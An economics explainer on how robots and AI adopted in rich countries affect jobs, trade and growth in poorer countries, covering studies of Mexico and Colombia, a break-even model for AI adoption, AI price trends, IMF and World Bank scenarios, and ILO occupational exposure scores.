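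China is far ahead in robot purchases but well behind Japan, Germany and South Korea in robots per worker. The Robot Report gives a figure of 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers for China, compared with 446 for Japan, 449 for Germany and 1,220 for South Korea, using the federation's usual measure. This is roughly what one would expect of a very large country that started late.

Which countries buy robots depends on more than income. Wages matter because a robot pays off sooner where labour is expensive, and ageing matters too. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute Europe's lead over the United States largely to its faster ageing, and the federation expects labour shortages to keep demand growing in China. Government policy has also played a part. Guangdong province alone promised $150 billion for robots and innovation centres, according to Giuntella and colleagues.

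### When the robots are in another country

Since the 1960s, American firms have shipped parts to Mexico, where workers assemble them into finished goods for export back to the United States. A robot in Ohio that can do the assembly can replace those workers, even if their own town has never had a robot. Firms may move production home (reshoring) or never move it abroad. Both reduce employment in Mexico.

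*Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) estimated the effect of American robots on 1,805 Mexican local labour markets between 1990 and 2015. To illustrate his measure of exposure with made-up numbers, suppose American carmakers add 10,000 robots, and car imports from Mexico were worth 5 percent of American car output before robots spread. Faber counts 500 of those robots as competing with Mexican workers. He assigns 50 of them to a town with a tenth of Mexico's export workers in the car industry.

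Faber found that American robots left Mexico with about 270,000 fewer jobs by 2015 than it would otherwise have had. Low-educated machine operators were the worst affected. Exports and the number of export factories fell in the same places, which supports the idea that the losses came through trade. Faber controlled for the 1994 North American trade agreement and competition from China, both of which hit Mexican factories in these years. His estimate probably leaves out any benefit that cheaper American goods brought to all of Mexico.

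All of the effect came after 2000. Between 1990 and 2000, when there were fewer robots and they could do less, Faber found no significant change. The losses in Mexico therefore overlapped with the losses in the United States, instead of following them by a decade or two. Mexico's own robots had no clear effect on employment.

Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, studied the same two countries from 2004 to 2014 and found a milder effect. One more robot per thousand American workers lowered the growth of exports per worker from Mexico to the United States by 6.7 percent. The United States added only about half that many robots in the period, so the actual reduction in export growth was probably between 3 and 4 percent. Total wage employment in Mexico did not fall. Manufacturing jobs declined in places where workers did tasks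 that robots can do, but increased elsewhere.

Faber points to several differences in method. He sorted towns by what they exported before 1990, whereas Artuc and colleagues used employment from 2000 and exports from 2004. Robots could already have influenced both by then, which is a reason to give Faber's estimate somewhat more weight. The two studies agree on exports and on who was most at risk, but they disagree on whether the displaced workers, or others in their place, found jobs.

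Colombia is an even clearer test, because it had just 124 industrial robots in 2016, so any effect of robots on its workers had to come from abroad. Kugler and colleagues' *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (2021) used social security records from 2011 to 2016, which show when a worker joined or left a formal job. In industries where American firms had added many robots, Colombian employers dismissed more people and hired fewer, and wages fell. The effects were larger for women, older workers and employees of small and medium-sized firms, and in places that had exported a lot to the United States.

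However, Kugler and colleagues found no significant effect across whole local labour markets. The industries that lost jobs were small, and firms that bought American inputs seem to have gained a little from lower prices. Social security records leave out informal work, so they don't show how many dismissed workers moved into it or what they earned there.

Stemmler (2019) studied Brazil using a method similar to Faber's. According to Faber, Stemmler found that foreign robots reduced manufacturing employment by cutting Brazil's exports of finished goods.

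### Why robots can also raise imports from poorer countries

Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018) compared many countries and industries and found nearly the opposite. When industries in rich countries adopted more robots, they bought more from developing countries on average, and sold them even more. Stapleton and Webb (2020) found a similar pattern in Spanish data, where firms that adopted robots became more productive and imported more from developing countries.

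These results are compatible with those for Mexico, Colombia and Brazil, because robots change both how much a rich country's factories produce and what share of their work they buy from abroad. Suppose foreign suppliers provide 30 percent of the value of a washing machine, and robots let the manufacturer bring home enough of this work to cut the share to 24 percent. If lower costs raise output by 25 percent, imports stay the same. Imports rise if output grows by more than that, and fall if it grows by less.

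The effect on a supplier depends a lot on what it makes. A factory that supplies wiring to a manufacturer gains when the manufacturer's output grows, as long as robots can't make the wiring, but a factory that assembles the finished machine does the task that the robots took over. Mexico specialized in assembly for American firms, and the losses Stemmler found in Brazil were also in finished goods. This may be why Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers did not find higher imports from developing countries when they looked at American robots alone.

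Higher imports don't guarantee more jobs for the exporters, because the orders may go to a different country or to a factory with its own robots. Imports from developing countries as a group can rise while one Mexican border town loses many jobs. Other cross-country studies, including one by Carbonero and colleagues, found that robots in rich countries reduced offshoring and cost many jobs in emerging economies, so the average effect is still in dispute.

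The studies of Mexico and Colombia are more useful than the average for understanding the order in which automation affects countries. They show that workers there can lose jobs around the time a rich country adopts the machines, well before their own country does.

### Factories that stop hiring early

Automation abroad may also prevent jobs from being created. In the countries that industrialized early, the share of workers in manufacturing rose as incomes grew, peaked, and then fell as people moved into services. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), Dani Rodrik argued that countries that industrialized later reach the peak sooner, at lower incomes and with a smaller share of their workers in manufacturing.

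Rodrik used data on 42 countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s to estimate how large a manufacturing sector a country of a given income and population usually had. He found that this size shrank over the decades, in both employment and output. Manufacturing had peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy at incomes of around $14,000 per person, in 1990 dollars, while in India and many African countries it seemed to have peaked at around $700. The decline was especially bad in Latin America, while Asian exporters of manufactured goods mostly escaped it.

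Both labour-saving machinery and trade can explain the loss of factory jobs. A country that opens to trade has to accept the world price of manufactured goods, which falls if factories elsewhere become more productive. Its factories may then close even if they have not automated. Rodrik thought both explanations applied. Rich countries lost factory jobs but largely kept up their manufacturing output, as one would expect if machines replaced workers. Latin America lost ground in both jobs and output, which fits import competition better.

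Industrial robots can't have started the decline in Latin America, which was already under way in the 1980s. Faber found no effect of American robots on Mexico even in the 1990s. After 2000, the effects of robots and trade are harder to separate. When an American robot takes over work from a Mexican assembly plant, Mexico's exports fall, so the loss would look like a trade problem in national statistics.

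Later research has questioned how general the pattern is. Haraguchi, Cheng and Smeets (2017) found that manufacturing had not become less important for developing countries taken together. It had moved to a few very populous ones, above all China, so the jobs that other countries lost had not disappeared. Kruse, Mensah, Sen and de Vries (2023) used newer data, up to 2018, and found that manufacturing's share of employment had begun to rise again in many African and Asian countries, so some of the early peaks may not have been true peaks.

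Much of the new African employment, though, was in small, unregistered firms that sell to local customers. A tailor's workshop counts as manufacturing, but it is unlikely to raise productivity as export factories did in South Korea. So it looks doubtful that poor countries have already passed their manufacturing peak, as the strong version of Rodrik's claim holds, but the worry about export factories is still reasonable. Some economists now have a similar worry about office work.

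### From robots to AI software

About two-thirds of the cost of a factory robot goes to local specialists who install, program and maintain it, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. Faber notes that such specialists are easier to find in the United States than in Mexico. This helps keep robots in countries that already have a lot of industry. AI software needs only an internet connection, so the 15 years or so between the American and Chinese robot waves is a poor guide to how long AI will take to spread between countries.

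But a firm needs more than the connection. AT&T struggled to automate operators' work because it was tied to everything else the company did, and the same can be true of an insurance clerk's work. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a distinction between uses of AI that fit into an existing process, such as checking card payments for fraud, and uses that require a firm to redesign the process. The first kind could spread very quickly. The second could take years even in rich countries, but it is very unlikely to take the nine decades that dial telephones took, because a software company can sell the same redesign to many firms.

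Small size may also be less of an obstacle to adopting AI than it was for the telephone exchanges. AT&T had to install switching equipment in every town, however few calls people made there. AI companies can charge by use, so a firm with three employees can try the software for a few dollars. This removes one cause of delay in poorer countries, even if few firms there have office staff to replace.

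The results for Mexico and Colombia probably carry over best to exporters of office services, because there, too, the customer decides whether to automate. The customer may also be able to act faster. Kugler and colleagues describe how Group Phoenix, a packaging company, expanded a plant in Virginia in 2016 and moved 145 jobs there from Colombia, investing $48.7 million, or about $336,000 per job. An American bank that wants software to answer its calls has to pay for the software and for fitting it into its systems, but it doesn't have to build a plant, and it may be able to let its call-centre contract expire.

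Suppliers may also gain less from AI than from robots. A factory with robots still needs steel, wiring and other parts, and it buys more of them when it produces more. An AI system that replaces a claims office needs chips and electricity, which mostly come from elsewhere. Exporters of office services could still gain if lower costs lead customers to order more of the work that people continue to do.

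Robots and AI are also becoming harder to treat separately. The International Federation of Robotics expects AI to make robots more capable and easier programming to lower the cost of installing them. It also expects manufacturers to build more capacity in high-wage countries, which will increase demand for automation. If so, factories in a country such as Mexico could face more competition from robots abroad while its exporters of office services face competition from AI.

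Workers who lose office jobs to AI may also have fewer alternatives than the young women who entered the workforce after telephone operators' jobs were automated. Those women could become typists and secretaries because firms needed far more people to handle paperwork. AI can do much of that work too, so a similar recovery would have to come from other occupations.

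## Economic models of who automates first

AT&T automated its big-city telephone exchanges long before most small-town ones, because one conversion there replaced far more operators. A firm that considers AI for its office work faces a similar sum. It pays once to connect the software to its records, rewrite its procedures and train its staff, and after that it saves a little on every task. Automation pays if

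(w − a) × N > F

Here w is what a worker costs per task, and a is what AI costs per task, including the pay of someone to check its answers. N is the number of tasks the system will do in its lifetime, and F is the one-off cost of integration.

Suppose the task is answering a customer's email. A worker costs $4 per email in a rich country and $0.50 in a poor one, while AI and its integration cost the same in both. With an integration cost of $200,000, the firms break even at these volumes:

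| Cost of AI per email, with checking | Break-even in the rich country | Break-even in the poor country |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 56,000 emails | 2,000,000 emails |
| $0.10 | 51,000 emails | 500,000 emails |
| Nothing | 50,000 emails | 400,000 emails |

Cheaper AI hardly changes the decision in the rich country, where the firm was already saving $3.60 per email. In the poor country, reducing the AI's cost per email from 40 cents to 10 quadruples the saving and cuts the break-even volume by three-quarters. But even if AI were free, the poor country's firm would need eight times the rich country's volume to break even, because it would save only an eighth as much per email. At that point, only cheaper integration could lower its break-even volume further.

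If a clerk answers 10,000 emails a year and the system lasts three years, the rich-country firm needs about two clerks' worth of work to break even. The poor-country firm needs 67 clerks' worth if AI costs 40 cents per email, or 17 if it costs 10 cents. Few firms in poorer countries have that many people doing one kind of office work. But if local programmers can do the integration at local pay, and this lowers the cost to $25,000, the firm breaks even at 62,500 emails with AI at 10 cents, or about two clerks' worth, which is close to the rich-country figure.

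A World Bank survey of formal firms in the United States and six developing countries fits the rule. On an index of how sophisticated a firm's use of AI is, with large American firms set at 100, American firms lead by 13 points among firms with 5 to 19 workers and by 48 points among bigger ones. This gap would be expected if small firms rarely have enough volume to justify automating in any country, while bigger firms have it mainly where wages are high. But better management in large American firms could also produce this pattern, so the survey doesn't prove that wages are the reason.

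### How long the poor country waits

If integration cost nothing, a firm could profit from automation as soon as AI became cheaper than its workers. Suppose AI's cost per task starts at c and falls at a constant rate g, so that after t years it is c × e^(−gt). It reaches a labour cost of w after ln(c/w)/g years. Subtracting the rich country's date from the poor country's eliminates c and leaves

delay = ln(rich wage / poor wage) / g

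If AI's cost halves every year, g is ln 2, or about 0.69. The eightfold gap between $4 and $0.50 then gives a delay of three years, because the cost must halve three times to fall from $4 to $0.50. The wages should be in dollars at market exchange rates, because most firms pay for AI that way.

The formula assumes that AI can already do the task but still costs more than $4. Often no system can do the task at all, and by the time one can, it costs less than the poor country's workers. Both countries then reach the threshold on the same day. In the email example, AI costs 40 cents, less than workers in either country, so only the fixed cost delays the poor-country firm.

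### What AI prices have done

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked token prices from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. With capability, speed and a few other features held constant, the price fell by 71 percent a year. At that rate, it takes 1.7 years to fall enough to offset an eightfold wage gap, so the three-year figure is too long for a task that needs only a fixed level of ability.

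However, the average price that buyers actually paid per token fell by only 17 percent a year. They took most of the improvement in the form of better models instead of smaller bills. Which rate to put into the formula makes a great difference to the delay, in years:

| Yearly fall in AI's cost | Wage gap of 4 | Wage gap of 8 | Wage gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% (constant quality) | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
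| 50% (the example) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 17% (average price paid) | 7.4 | 11.2 | 16.1 |

The top row suits a simple, stable task such as resetting passwords, where a firm can keep switching to the cheapest model that is good enough. The bottom row fits better for work that always needs the best model available. Both are approximate because they give prices per token, and the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses. A system that works through a problem in many steps uses many more tokens than one that answers straight away.

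In a second series, from *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or about 74 percent a year. This is close to the 71 percent partly by coincidence, because the series doesn't hold quality constant and the median also falls when developers release more small, cheap models. List prices ranged from one cent to $150 per million tokens, so the price of AI depends a lot on which model the task requires.

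A firm benefits from falling AI prices only if it keeps switching models. Zhang and colleagues found that developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, and that they stop serving a typical model after sixteen months. Switching on OpenRouter means changing one line of text, but a bank that has tested a model on its own customers' complaints has to test the next one too. Firms like this therefore pay part of the supposedly one-off integration cost again every year or two.

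### What the delay formula leaves out

Checking the output is probably the largest cost of AI not included in token prices. If local staff do the checking in 5 percent of the time the task used to take, the software's break-even price falls by 5 percent in both countries, so the delay stays the same. But if the poor country's firm needs a scarce specialist who costs 60 cents per email, it will never automate work that its clerks do for 50 cents.

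Language can have that effect, because a system that makes more mistakes in Hausa than in English needs more checking and may still produce answers that the firm can't send. Power cuts reduce the saving because a firm that has to keep its clerks for the hours when the system is down still pays their wages. Regulation may require a human to make the decision, however cheap automation is. A shortage of people who can set up the software raises F, which the formula leaves out. That is a serious omission where most firms are small.

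Another problem is that firms in most countries rent AI from abroad. According to AMRO's *AI as a Service* (2026), suppliers can change the price of access, restrict it or withdraw it. Such changes matter more to an employer that saves little by using AI. If the price of AI rises from 40 to 50 cents per email, the rich-country firm's saving shrinks from $3.60 to $3.50 per email, and the poor-country firm's disappears. Zhang and colleagues note that two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, did become more expensive once their promotional launch prices ended.

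Most of the factors the formula omits lengthen the delay, so its estimate is close to a minimum for domestic firms in poor countries. The estimate is more accurate for offices that serve foreign customers.

### Why offshored work follows a different rule

Suppose the worker who costs 50 cents per email is in Manila and works for an American bank. The bank has already paid the $200,000 to automate the emails its American staff used to answer for $4 each. If it can use the same system for the emails it sends to Manila, it saves 10 cents on each, starting with the first. A Philippine bank that pays the same wages and buys the same AI would still have to automate two million emails to break even.

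The American bank also compares AI with the contractor's price, which must cover rent, managers and profit as well as wages. If the contractor charges 80 cents per email, AI becomes worthwhile at 80 cents instead of 50. If AI's cost halves every year, that happens about 2.3 years after AI becomes cheaper than the American staff, rather than three.

The Manila office's low price protects it for a while. When AI costs $1 per email, the bank will automate at home and keep the offshore contract, or even send more work to Manila. Steady hiring there would then be weak evidence of what will happen once AI costs 70 cents.

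The bank may have to pay to extend its system, especially if it offshores the cases its software can't handle. But offshored work usually comes with written procedures and digital records, which make integration easier. The World Bank found that after ChatGPT's release, hiring in South Asia slowed more at globally connected firms than at local firms with no foreign customers. This fits the argument that the foreign customer's decision comes first, though slower adoption by the local firms would produce a similar difference.

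### How AI abroad can make a country poorer

The break-even rule takes wages and prices as given. But if many firms in rich countries automate at once, wages, export prices and the return on investment change, and these changes can affect countries that have automated nothing.

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) modelled two countries, one advanced and one developing, in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. As they explain in the World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020), both countries produce goods with labour, capital and "robots", which include AI as well as machines. Robots replace workers, and the AI revolution is represented as an increase in the robots' productivity.

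In a model with one advanced and one developing country, the advanced country already uses more robots when robots begin to improve, because its wages are higher. Suppose robots do 20 percent of the work there and 2 percent in the developing country. A 50 percent improvement in robots then adds the equivalent of 10 percent more work in the advanced country and 1 percent in the developing one. The extra robots also make ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, more profitable in the advanced country. Investors therefore move money there from the developing country, whose output falls for a time because it has less capital.

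In another version of the model, robots can replace only unskilled workers. A country with many such workers exports goods that need a lot of unskilled labour, and robots elsewhere make those goods cheaper. Its terms of trade worsen, so it has to export more to pay for the same imports, and its output may fall permanently.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show how world output can rise while a whole country loses. In their simplest model, the world makes goods from capital K and labour L:

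Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Capital here includes the skills of educated workers. Its owners receive a share α of all income, and unskilled workers receive the rest. The developing country has only unskilled labour. An invention that replaces labour raises α, and firms adopt it if there is more than one unit of capital per worker, in the model's units.

If the world has two units of capital per worker and the invention raises α from 0.4 to 0.5, output per worker rises from 1.32 to 1.41, or 7 percent. Labour's share falls from 60 to 50 percent, so labour income per worker falls from 0.79 to 0.71, or 11 percent. The developing country has only labour income, so it loses the full 11 percent. A country that owns some capital earns more from it, and in this example comes out ahead if it has at least 47 percent of the world's average capital per worker.

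The loss depends on capital being only moderately plentiful. With ten units of capital per worker, the same invention raises output by 26 percent and labour income by 5 percent, because the growth in output outweighs the fall in labour's share. Higher returns should also lead people to build up more capital, which in the two-factor model leaves workers better off in the long run. Korinek and Stiglitz show that workers can miss out on this gain if production also needs something that people can't accumulate, such as land, because its owners may take the gains.

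A government could tax the winners and pay the losers within its own country, but there is no government to do that between countries. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that developing countries spend on education and infrastructure, which employ people now and raise productivity later, and look for growth in agriculture and services as well as in export factories. They also propose international tax and competition rules, since most of the winning companies are in a few rich countries.

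Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, reach a related result with a newer IMF model. In the model, advanced Asian economies adopt AI early and immediately grow faster. The others adopt later, and until then more expensive capital slows their growth. The authors call the divergence temporary but potentially long-lasting, and they find that better education and productivity reforms lead to earlier adoption.

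All three models support the idea that poorer countries could lose before they gain, through trade and the cost of capital. The models fit generative AI less well because of their assumption about which workers it replaces. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is a country that exports textiles made by unskilled workers, but chatbots can't do that manual work. For now, the terms-of-trade argument applies better to India's and the Philippines' exports of office services than to Bangladesh's exports of clothes. It would apply to both if AI could control machines well enough to do manual work cheaply.

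### The IMF's multi-country simulation

The divergence models show what could happen without saying how large it would be. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, put numbers on it with the IMF's model of the world economy. They first estimated how much AI would raise each region's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

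region's gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could strongly affect. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The United States scores 0.77 on it and the low-income group scores 0.35. Access is 1 if a region can get the technology freely.

For example, in services and construction that countries mostly don't trade, exposure is 0.67 in the United States and 0.47 in the low-income group. Multiplying by preparedness gives 0.52 and 0.16, so the productivity gain in the low-income group is about a third of the US gain. The difference in preparedness accounts for more of this gap than the difference in exposure does.

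The size of the benchmark is very uncertain. Daron Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of the tasks that AI could do, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed 50 percent of a much larger set of tasks. Cerutti and colleagues therefore ran a low case, with a 1.5 percent productivity gain in the United States over ten years, and a high case with 4.3 percent. With full access everywhere, they found these increases in GDP after ten years:

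| Region | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies, including Japan and the United Kingdom | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and elsewhere | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia (without China), Russia and elsewhere | 1.0% | 3.0% |
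| Low-income group | 0.9% | 2.7% |

China scores well on preparedness, but it has many factory workers, and the exposure measure counts their jobs as little affected by AI. Halving emerging and low-income countries' access to AI, for instance through export controls, costs them about one percentage point of GDP in the high case. Raising their preparedness to that of the best country in their group narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

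This simulation includes no delay between regions, though it is often cited for the claim that AI reaches poor countries later. Its formula scales one path of productivity gains up or down, so every region starts in the same year and poorer ones gain less. It also leaves out wages. The break-even rule suggests that low wages would make automating many tasks unprofitable, so the estimates for poorer countries could be too high even if the preparedness scores are right.

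The results are also limited evidence about employment, because the model has no unemployment and workers move between sectors without friction. The "low-income" group has eight countries, including Nigeria, Bangladesh and Cambodia, and the World Bank classes most of the eight as lower-middle-income. Mozambique is in a residual group, for which Cerutti and colleagues used the low-income group's exposure and preparedness.

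### The World Bank's scenarios

The World Bank extended several published estimates of AI's effect on productivity to 52 countries and found gains more than twice as large in advanced economies as in emerging and developing ones. In its most optimistic case, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in emerging and developing ones. In the least optimistic case, AI adds only a tenth of a percentage point to potential growth in advanced economies.

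These figures are based on the assumption that exposure and adoption will stay at their current levels, which is wrong because AI is still spreading. They are useful for showing what effect the existing gap would have if it lasted. In June, the World Bank (2026) published global scenarios that also vary with how fast and how widely AI is adopted. According to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*, the 2030s are the strongest decade for world growth since the 1970s in the optimistic scenarios, while the less optimistic ones don't fully reverse the recent slowdown.

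For jobs, a second set of scenarios in the *World Development Report* is more informative, because it changes what AI can do and how many people use it. Low- and middle-income countries now have about half the exposure of high-income ones. The World Bank projects their exposure in 2035 under three assumptions:

| Scenario | What changes | Employment exposed in low- and middle-income countries, 2035 |
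|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | Each year, AI reaches 2.5% of the occupations it doesn't yet affect | 25% |
| Moderate progress with more office work | The same, while the mix of jobs moves towards that of today's rich countries | just above 30% |
| Advanced progress | Each year, AI reaches 10% of the remaining occupations, including routine manual ones | over 50% |

The advanced scenario would undo much of the protection that poorer countries get from having few office jobs. But employers there wouldn't necessarily automate the exposed jobs. A machine that picks fruit has to be built, shipped and repaired, and the worker it would replace may earn a few dollars a day, so low wages would probably delay manual automation much longer than office automation.

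The World Bank's adoption scenarios start from the share of people who used ChatGPT in 2025. In the baseline, use follows a curve like the internet's and reaches 95 percent in high-income countries and 75 percent elsewhere by 2055. Use in low- and middle-income countries grows more than tenfold in ten years, but the gap with high-income countries still widens from 24 percentage points to 46, because richer countries are further up the steep part of the curve. In the faster scenario, use rises in a straight line to 95 percent in both groups by 2055, so the gap narrows.

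The World Bank concludes that adoption matters more than technical progress, because its fast adoption scenario multiplies ChatGPT use by almost 20 while its advanced technology scenario multiplies exposure by only four. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because use has more room to grow than exposure. Use couldn't grow almost twentyfold if much more than 5 percent of people already used ChatGPT, whereas exposure can't rise much beyond fourfold before it covers most jobs. ChatGPT use is also a poor measure of AI use in China, where people mostly use other systems.

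Neither set of scenarios estimates how many workers lose or find jobs. The World Bank's separate model of Poland comes closer because it includes AI replacing people who do cognitive work. Employment shifts greatly in this model, and the effect of those shifts depends on how easily workers can move to new tasks. Poland also permanently loses some of the gains in the model if it adopts AI late.

### How fast AI will spread

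In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly. They distinguish between improving AI models, turning them into useful products, and changing how organizations work. The last step takes longest because people have to learn, managers have to redesign jobs, and mistakes in areas such as medicine can do serious harm. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners first had to rearrange the buildings around it. Lee's *Diffusion, not just innovation, to determine AI impact* (April 2026) argues that early evidence points to a similar path for AI.

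The opposing view is that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using ordinary software, can do much of the adapting themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that firms would find an AI that works like a remote employee far easier to adopt than a chatbot. An agent can read the procedures manual, log into the old billing system and write the code that connects it to the new one, all of which people had to do by hand for earlier business software.

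In the break-even rule, this dispute is about F, the cost of integration. If agents cut F from $200,000 to $20,000, with AI at 10 cents per email, the poor-country firm breaks even at 50,000 emails instead of 500,000. Over three years, that is the work of about two clerks instead of 17. A fall in F would therefore make automation worth the cost for many smaller firms in poorer countries, which cheaper tokens alone can't do.

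Recent data partly support each side. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly sales of tokens through OpenRouter rose from 12 billion in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, and that agents now dominate its largest applications. A leading model on OpenRouter loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks as buyers move to newer ones. But these buyers are software developers who want to be able to switch, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies, with systems they have already tested, to move more slowly. In the World Bank's survey, 24 percent of American firms used agents, automated workflows or similarly advanced AI, compared with an average of 10 percent in the six developing countries.

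Agents seem likely to greatly shorten the technical part of integration, and the argument for slow diffusion was strongest when that part was expensive. Agents help less with the other obstacles. An agent could have drafted AT&T's applications to its regulators, but the regulators would still have had to approve them. Someone also has to scan records that exist only on paper before an agent can read them, and a power cut would interrupt its work. These obstacles are more common in poorer countries, so agents could speed up automation everywhere and still leave a long delay between when a bank in New York automates and when one in Maputo does.

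The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) says AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly fix gaps in power, connectivity, skills and institutions. These gaps are most of what has held these countries back before, and progress has been slow. Imam and Temple (2026) estimate in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* that countries in the lowest productivity group can expect to take about 25 years to leave it if their people's education and skills are above a certain threshold, and about 65 years if they are below it.

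Those estimates describe a world without capable AI. Imam and Temple think AI could help poorer countries catch up if it makes it easier for them to learn and apply new methods, and widen the gap if it mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms. An exporter's foreign customers can automate before either happens. If AI agents make integration cheap in New York, a company there could end its contract with a supplier in Manila within a couple of years, while the productivity gains that might create other jobs in the Philippines would still depend on the slower changes there.

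## Estimates of which jobs AI could affect, country by country

The IMF's simulation and the World Bank's scenarios both depend on an estimate of how much of each country's work AI could do. Economists have made many such estimates for rich countries, but several of the most recent ones for poorer countries are based on a single set of occupational scores, which the ILO published in 2025 with NASK, a Polish state research institute.

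### From tasks to occupations

Researchers who measure exposure usually start from O*NET, an American database of what people do in each occupation, so they have to assume that a bookkeeper in Dakar does the same tasks as one in Denver. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) instead used Poland's official classification, which lists 29,753 tasks in 2,541 occupations. That is about ten times as many tasks as in the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), and the Polish codes match ISCO's. Because Poland has widespread internet access and plenty of digital equipment, the researchers treat it as close to an upper limit on how much of a job AI could automate.

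Three language models first scored every Polish task from 0 (AI can't do it) to 1 (AI can do it without a person). All three gave clerical tasks the highest scores, but their scores differed for much of the rest. Gemini Flash 1.5, for example, put most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o spread their scores more widely.

Because of these disagreements, the researchers also surveyed 1,640 people working in Poland about a sample of 2,861 tasks. Each person rated 35 tasks from their own broad occupational group, such as managers or machine operators. Polish and international experts then reviewed many of the same tasks and settled on a new score where they disagreed sharply with the workers. The researchers gave the human scores to an AI model, which used them to predict scores for the tasks in ISCO. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores.

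The scores are still opinions about what AI can do, and some of the workers had little information on which to base them. "Don't know" answers were about twice as common in manual and technical jobs as in others. The survey's introduction described AI that could write, translate, program and make images, but didn't mention agents that carry out many steps on their own. The scores for office work are therefore probably too low for the AI of late 2026, although the ranking of occupations may not have changed much.

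### Why the spread of scores matters

Two occupations can both include tasks that AI does well and still be affected very differently. Suppose a shop assistant has four tasks: answering questions about products (0.6), checking stock (0.5), working the till (0.25) and stacking shelves (0.05). The average score is 0.35, but the scores vary widely (standard deviation 0.22). AI could help with half the job, but a person would still have to stack the shelves. A data-entry clerk whose four tasks score 0.75, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.65 has an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so little of the job would be left for a person.

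The ILO–NASK index uses both numbers to sort occupations into six categories, of which the top four, called gradients, count as exposed:

| Category | Average score | Variation between tasks | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | Very low | Low | Little effect |
| Minimal exposure | Low | A few tasks with moderate scores | Little effect |
| Gradient 1 | Fairly low | High | Augmentation |
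| Gradient 2 | Moderate | Mixed | Augmentation |
| Gradient 3 | High | Mixed | Growing risk of automation |
| Gradient 4 | Highest | Low | Highest risk of automation |

Many sales workers and drivers are in gradient 1. Gradient 4 is mostly clerical jobs, plus some highly digital ones such as finance and insurance agents. Worldwide, about one worker in four has some exposure, and 3.3 percent are in gradient 4.

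American data give some support for using the variation in exposure across an occupation's tasks as well as the average. According to Gmyrek and colleagues, a study by Hampole and colleagues found that labour demand falls as an occupation's average exposure rises, but increases with the variation between its tasks. However, the label "augmentation" means only that AI could do some of the tasks of workers in gradients 1 and 2 and not others. Nobody checked whether these workers become more productive with AI.

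### From occupations to countries

Murugan and colleagues turned the occupational scores into national ones by averaging them, with each occupation weighted by the number of people in it:

national exposure = (c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …) / (c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here c is the number of workers in an occupation and e is its score. The table applies the formula to two invented countries, with invented scores:

| Occupation group | Score | Rich country: share of workers | Contribution | Poor country: share of workers | Contribution |
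|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.60 | 10% | 0.060 | 1% | 0.006 |
| Managers, professionals, technicians | 0.40 | 45% | 0.180 | 6% | 0.024 |
| Shop and service workers | 0.30 | 20% | 0.060 | 18% | 0.054 |
| Farm, factory and other manual workers | 0.12 | 25% | 0.030 | 75% | 0.090 |
| National exposure | | | 0.330 | | 0.174 |

Clerks are ten times as common in the rich country as in the poor one, but the rich country's score is only 1.9 times as high. More than half of the poor country's score comes from manual workers, who each have a very small score but make up three-quarters of the workforce. National averages therefore show a smaller gap between rich and poor countries than a count of highly exposed jobs would.

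Across 141 countries, Murugan and colleagues found scores ranging from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, a ratio of 2.6. Subsistence farmers, fishers, hunters and gatherers account for 69 percent of Burundi's score, and only 3 percent of its workers have white-collar jobs. In Luxembourg, which has an unusually large financial industry, business and administration professionals and associate professionals account for 39 percent of the score.

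A country's share of white-collar workers explains 91 percent of the variation in national scores, or 96 percent if sales workers are counted as white-collar. National income per person (on a logarithmic scale) explains 77 percent. Office jobs have high scores and a country's score is an average over its jobs, so the national index mostly reflects the share of workers in office jobs.

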